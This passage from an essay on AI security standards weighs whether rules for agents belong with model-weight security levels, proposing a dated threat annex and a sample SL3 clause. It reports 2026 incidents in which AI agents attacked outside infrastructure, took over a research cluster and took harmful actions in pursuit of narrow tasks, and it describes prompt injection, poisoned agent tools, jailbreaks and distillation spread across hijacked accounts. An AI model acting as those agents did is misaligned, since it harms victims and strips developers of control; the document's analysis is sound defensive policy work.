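The relevant catalog entries all existed before the incidents. OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and ATLAS added Escape to Host in February 2026. OWASP's introduction to the list named no incident for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, but the OpenAI case is now a large example. Some of the software flaws were unknown until the agents found them, so even a catalog updated daily could not have listed them. A requirement for independent layers of isolation, which RAND's benchmarks have included since 2024, would have applied whether or not the flaws were known.

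The developers' fixes also make the two problems hard to separate. Anthropic discusses weight theft together with the risk that its own models might hack their way out of its systems. Under a security program that mostly predates the July incidents, it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both steps protect against spies and hijacked agents. OpenAI responded to its incident similarly, restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and adding alerts for unusual volumes of data.

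### How incidents become public

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its first three incidents. Both companies' accounts therefore trace back to a victim noticing a break-in. If an agent copied weights without leaving its developer's network, there would be no outside victim to report it. The developer might also keep quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid helping other thieves.

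The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe. If three incidents had reached weights and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.8³, or 51%.

A company can also miss incidents it is trying to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that misused its access entirely within Anthropic's network.

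Outside investigators have not settled the question for OpenAI either. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the takeover of the research cluster on July 19, though it did engage the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Before publishing its findings, METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. A useful investigation would examine which credentials the agents held, which storage systems those credentials could access, and how much data left the network.

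The public incidents could also exaggerate the danger from agents in everyday use. The models in ExploitGym had reduced safeguards and instructions to hack, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about agents that misbehave on their own, but less so about an agent controlled by an attacker who wants the weights and keeps trying.

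### Copying a model through its public interface

An attacker can also gain much of a model's value without obtaining its weights, by training an imitation on the model's answers (distillation). The imitation may be worse than the original, but the attacker can run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND counts distillation as an attack on weights, while OWASP now treats it as a form of Unbounded Consumption.

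Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. Suppose an attacker needs a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token. Those answers total 4 gigabytes and would take about nine hours to send at 1 megabit per second, while the weights of a two-terabyte model would take 185 days. The developer cannot block the answers either, because customers pay for them.

Limits on queries are more useful, but only if the developer can tell which accounts belong together. At 1,000 answers a day per account, collecting a million would take one account almost three years, but a thousand accounts could do it in a day. An attacker could steal keys from hijacked customer agents and spread the queries over accounts that look legitimate. Poor security at many customers could therefore help someone imitate the model, even though none of those customers could reach the weights.

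Distillation can cause harm similar to weight theft, because both can give a rival or a criminal a capable model that the developer does not control. Most defenses against it are application security measures, such as checking who opens accounts and looking for unusual patterns of use. The draft SL5 standard avoids the problem by barring public access to its isolated network, but a company that sells access to its model over the internet cannot do this.

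Unauthorized use is a related problem that does not require a copy of the model's weights. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). A developer that discovers such users can cut off their access, but it cannot recall copied weights or an imitation that someone has already trained.

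## Separate standards, one standard, or fixed levels with changing annexes

Rules for agents could go in their own standard, in the weight-security levels, or in a list that accompanies those levels. Most customers' agents can't reach a developer's weights, but the developer's own agents sometimes can, so one arrangement may not suit both. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks is a useful starting point because it used to have separate standards for deployment and security and has since partly combined them.

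### Anthropic's two standards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines two kinds of standard. Deployment Standards cover the safe use of a model by customers and employees. Security Standards protect models, especially their weights, from unauthorized access, theft or compromise. The policy grades both by AI Safety Level (ASL), and a new capability can require a higher level of one without the other.

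| Capability the model has reached | Deployment Standard | Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programs | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
| Full automation of an entry-level Anthropic researcher's work | No increase specified | ASL-3 |
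| Dramatic acceleration of AI development | No increase specified | At least ASL-4 |

At ASL-3, the Deployment Standard dealt with people who misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm, so it was not a full standard for application security. For example, it would not have covered an attacker who used hidden text to make a customer's agent forward a contract.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer has two standards. This version took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. Under the heading "ASL-3 protections", it groups security controls with filters that block dangerous content. It recommends that developers make one "strong argument" covering the use of their products and the theft of their weights. For the most dangerous capabilities, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak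 the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The policy therefore sets one goal for protecting against product misuse and weight theft, though the measures for each still differ.

The change is weak evidence against separate standards. Anthropic (2026) explained the February 2026 rewrite by saying that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. None of these reasons concerns the division between deployment and security.

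The policy's first version took effect on September 19, 2023, and it was revised eight times over the next 1,023 days, or about once every four months. The revisions came on October 15, 2024; March 31 and May 14, 2025; and February 24, April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026.

### The case for separate standards

Separate standards let a developer strengthen only the protection a particular risk calls for. A model that can do a researcher's job is worth stealing, but that alone may not justify filtering customers' questions more strictly. Anthropic's old thresholds reflected this difference.

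The two standards also had different remedies if Anthropic failed to meet them. If it could not meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If it could not meet the Security Standard, it would delete the weights. It could continue training a model with only the Security Standard in place, which makes sense because the weights can be stolen during training, before the model has any customers.

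Another argument for separation is an inference from who controls each kind of security. A bank that deploys an agent chooses the agent's tools and permissions, while only the developer can protect the weights. Under a single grade, the bank's settings could lower the developer's level. AIUC-1 illustrates this division of control because vendors seek certificates for their own agents, whereas one company was responsible for both standards in Anthropic's policy.

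Requirements also differ in lead time. Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings and chips because these take years to prepare, while the ASL-3 plans on Anthropic's updates page (2026) include content filters that staff would retrain rapidly after finding a new jailbreak. This difference is a weaker argument for separate standards than the others, because one document can set different deadlines for different requirements.

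The main objection to separate standards is that neither may fully cover a failure. Anthropic attributed its July incidents both to poor operational security and to its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An assessor who examined only one of these would have missed part of the cause. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models, along with sandboxes and code reviews.

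Supporters of separate standards can reply that the two could share a clause. Version 2.2 did this for partners' computers, where both standards required Anthropic to document how a model would meet their criteria. A similar clause could require any agent with a route to the weights to meet both standards. This would close the gap as long as the two groups of drafters kept their versions of the clause consistent.

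### The case for one standard

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that NIST write a single voluntary standard for both the confidentiality of AI systems and their integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorized changes. Its three levels would defend against the same attackers as RAND's SL3 to SL5, and NIST would start with the lowest. Banerjee and Aarne argue against a separate integrity standard because it would split security requirements across competing frameworks.

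This case is strong for theft and tampering. An intruder with full access to a storage system could copy the weights or replace them with a version that contains a backdoor. Many of the same access controls would prevent both. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. They count a protected model's inputs and outputs among the assets, since an attacker could poison the inputs or use the outputs to imitate the model.

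However, "deployment security" in *AI Integrity* means only checking that the deployed weights match an authorized copy, and proving to users that they have the model, standing instructions and behavior specification they were promised. A malicious email changes none of these, so an agent could pass every check and still forward the contract. Banerjee and Aarne recommend sandboxes, monitoring and limited autonomy elsewhere in the paper, but not in their list for the standard. Extending their argument from tampering to prompt injection is therefore an inference.

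*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI security standards cover training data, jailbreaks and distillation as well as weights, and that they limit what agents may execute and how they communicate. This supports covering all these subjects, but not necessarily in one graded document.

A combined standard would presumably also keep buyers from misreading a grade. A buyer who sees "SL5" in an advertisement might assume that the whole product is safe, when the grade covers only theft of the weights. A more precise name, such as RAND's newer "weight security levels", would help, but few buyers study what each certificate covers.

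A combined standard also needs a rule for turning the grades in each area into an overall level. If the overall level were the lowest grade in any area, as in FIPS 140, a developer with SL4 protection for its weights and SL1 protection against prompt injection would get SL1. It would then have little reason to pay for the stronger weight security. If the level were an average, strong weight security could make up for an agent that anyone can hijack. Showing both grades would avoid these problems, but it would be close to having two standards in one document.

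### The case for fixed levels with an annex

A third arrangement fixes the attacker and the required result for each level, and lists current threats in a dated annex. Part of the rationale comes from *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which explains that organizing safeguards by function protects against both known and unknown threats, even as technology changes. However, it can be hard to tell how well such safeguards cover particular threats. Catalogs such as MITRE ATLAS help with that, so the paper recommends using both approaches. Using the functional approach for the body of a graded standard and a threat catalog for its annex is an inference from that recommendation.

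FIPS 140 already has this structure for its lists of algorithms, and the draft SL5 standard keeps its detailed vetting rules in a separate document. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a looser version that sets goals outside the main policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic met this goal on October 6 and removed it from the roadmap on October 19, without reissuing the policy. But the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, so they are easier to revise than a binding annex.

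### A sample clause

The following SL3 clause is illustrative and does not come from any published standard. It applies to agents that have a network route to protected weights or hold credentials for the systems that store them.

1. A team of ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million and control over anything an agent reads is unlikely to obtain protected weights through that agent.
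2. The assessor tests this result against every technique in the current annex that applies to the system.
3. An independent committee issues the annex each January 15 and July 15. It may list only techniques that such a team could use, and it may not change paragraph 1.
4. Developers have 90 days to pass the tests for newly listed techniques, or 30 days after an urgent addition.
5. A certificate gives the date of the annex and lasts 12 months. It becomes "historical" if the developer misses a deadline under paragraph 4.

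MITRE added "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" to ATLAS in February 2026, so it would have missed the January annex and entered the July one, with a deadline of October 13. That is 260 days after researchers demonstrated the attack on OpenClaw on January 26. If the committee had issued an urgent addition on February 23, two weeks after MITRE's report, the deadline would have been March 25, 58 days after the demonstration.

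An assessor could test the technique by putting a harmful tool in a private copy of the registry that the developer's agents use. If one developer allows only tools that its staff have approved and signed, its agents should reject the harmful tool, and the developer would pass without changes. A second developer's agents might install the tool and obey it, but have no credentials for the weight storage. That developer would also pass, though its other data could still be at risk. If a third developer's agents could read the weights, it would have to change their permissions before the deadline.

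The new technique therefore adds a test for all three developers but requires only one to change its system, and paragraph 1 stays the same.

### Who may change the annex?

Adopting every ATLAS release automatically would be the simplest choice, but MITRE would then be setting obligations for developers whenever it updated a catalog it intends as a source of information. ATLAS recently gained about seven entries a month, and it includes techniques that have worked only in research.

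Developers know their own systems best, but they have an interest in an annex that is easy to meet. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard to exclude risks from insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, few employees were capable of such a theft, and large numbers of people were more likely to gain unrestricted use of a model through a jailbreak. That reasoning may be right, but Anthropic was changing a rule it was about to apply to itself.

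An independent committee is a better choice. It could include some developers' staff, publish its reasons and allow two weeks for comments, as NIST did for its recent small updates to SP 800-53. It would probably move more slowly than MITRE, so the clause allows urgent additions.

The estimate L + T/2 implies that if an annex came out every six months and developers had 90 days to comply, the list in force would be six months old on average. A quarterly annex would reduce this to 4.5 months, but developers would receive a new list just as the deadline for the previous one arrived. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own testing. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over better methods.

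Ninety days is enough to change permissions or software, but not to design a chip. If a technique required new hardware, the committee could accept a temporary measure that achieved the same result, such as disconnecting agents from the network that holds the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed temporary measures on similar terms.

An old certificate would remain a valid record of what the assessor tested. Once it became historical, existing customers could keep relying on it if they accepted the risk, but the developer couldn't use it to win new contracts. Federal agencies treat old FIPS 140-2 certificates similarly. If a regulation cited the annex, the agency that issued the regulation would normally have to adopt each new edition, so the clause would work best in contracts and voluntary policies.

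### Objections to the annex

Updates to an annex could make a level harder to reach without anyone voting to change the level itself. A company that promises SL3 in 2026 might face twice as many tests by 2028. But a promise to withstand a certain attacker already covers new methods that the attacker can use. If a new technique defeats the company's defenses, the company no longer meets the level, whether or not an annex lists the technique.

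This reply works only if the committee stays within its limits. Listing an attack that only an intelligence agency could carry out would move SL3 closer to SL4, and leaving out a common attack would make SL3 too easy to meet. The committee could publish its estimate of how feasible each attack is for each category of attacker, as RAND did in 2024. Developers and outside researchers could then challenge particular entries.

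A more difficult objection is that nobody may be able to resist all current attacks. No known filter reliably detects malicious instructions, so everyone would fail a rule that an agent must never obey one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers one solution, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards from the research organization FAR.AI. This separate standard for deployed models requires only known, widely used defenses against readily accessible attacks, and FAR.AI plans to update it as attacks and defenses improve. Several developers already use these defenses, so others should be able to adopt them. But a standard based on common practice will be low wherever common practice is poor, so it suits SL1 or SL2 better than the higher levels. FAR.AI also warns that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model".

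The sample clause avoids the problem another way, by requiring only that an agent fooled by an attacker can't reach the weights. Isolation can achieve this even if no filter works. This approach is less useful for a customer's agent that needs to read email and send files, because its legitimate access is enough to cause the harm.

Levels that specify results can also be too vague to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 10% on whether it paired its risk thresholds with quantitative containment thresholds. Anthropic had estimated that ASL-3 security would need 5–10% of its employees, but the review required a measurable standard for the safeguards themselves. The word "unlikely" in the sample clause is open to the same criticism.

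A number would help, but it would have to account for how many times an attacker can try. If an assessor makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so after 300 failed attempts it is probably below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer would also have to detect and stop the attacker early, or put further barriers between the agent and the weights.

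### Does speed justify separation?

The argument for keeping application security outside the weight-security levels began with the premise that threats to applications and agents change fast. Attack techniques do change fast, but defenses change much more slowly. ATLAS, for example, has added far more techniques than mitigations. The premise is therefore a stronger objection to a standard that lists attacks than to one that specifies defenses.

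The second premise, that graded standards change slowly, fits the main texts of FIPS 140 and IEC 62443 but is not a general rule. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the first 20 months, when it still had defined levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that those levels had serious consequences, because Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. But Anthropic, like AIUC, could change its text without the agreement of other companies or governments, and that freedom again seems to affect the speed of revision more than grading does.

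The third premise is that adding application security to weight-security levels would make either the application rules stale or the levels unstable. A changing annex can avoid this if the level itself specifies a result. The premise is stronger for levels that specify a fixed list of controls, an approach Anthropic now calls "overly rigid" for future AI capabilities. It also applies where nobody knows how to achieve the required result, and an annex can't solve that.

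The fourth premise, that defenders can separate application threats from weight theft, matters most. Defenders can do this for most customers' agents, but not for a developer's own agents that have a route to the weights, and only partly for distillation. The conclusion therefore holds for most customers' agents but not for application threats that can lead to theft or imitation of the model.

Where a rule belongs depends mainly on what an attack can reach and who can prevent it. Separate grades for customers' agents would make as much sense as they do now even if attackers invented nothing new for ten years, because a bank would still control its agent's permissions, the developer would still control the weights, and a hijacked agent would still expose the bank's files rather than the weights. A developer's internal agents belong in the weight-security levels even if attacks on them change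 every week, because leaving them out would leave a route to the weights ungraded. Rapid change in attacks is a reason to put the details in an annex.
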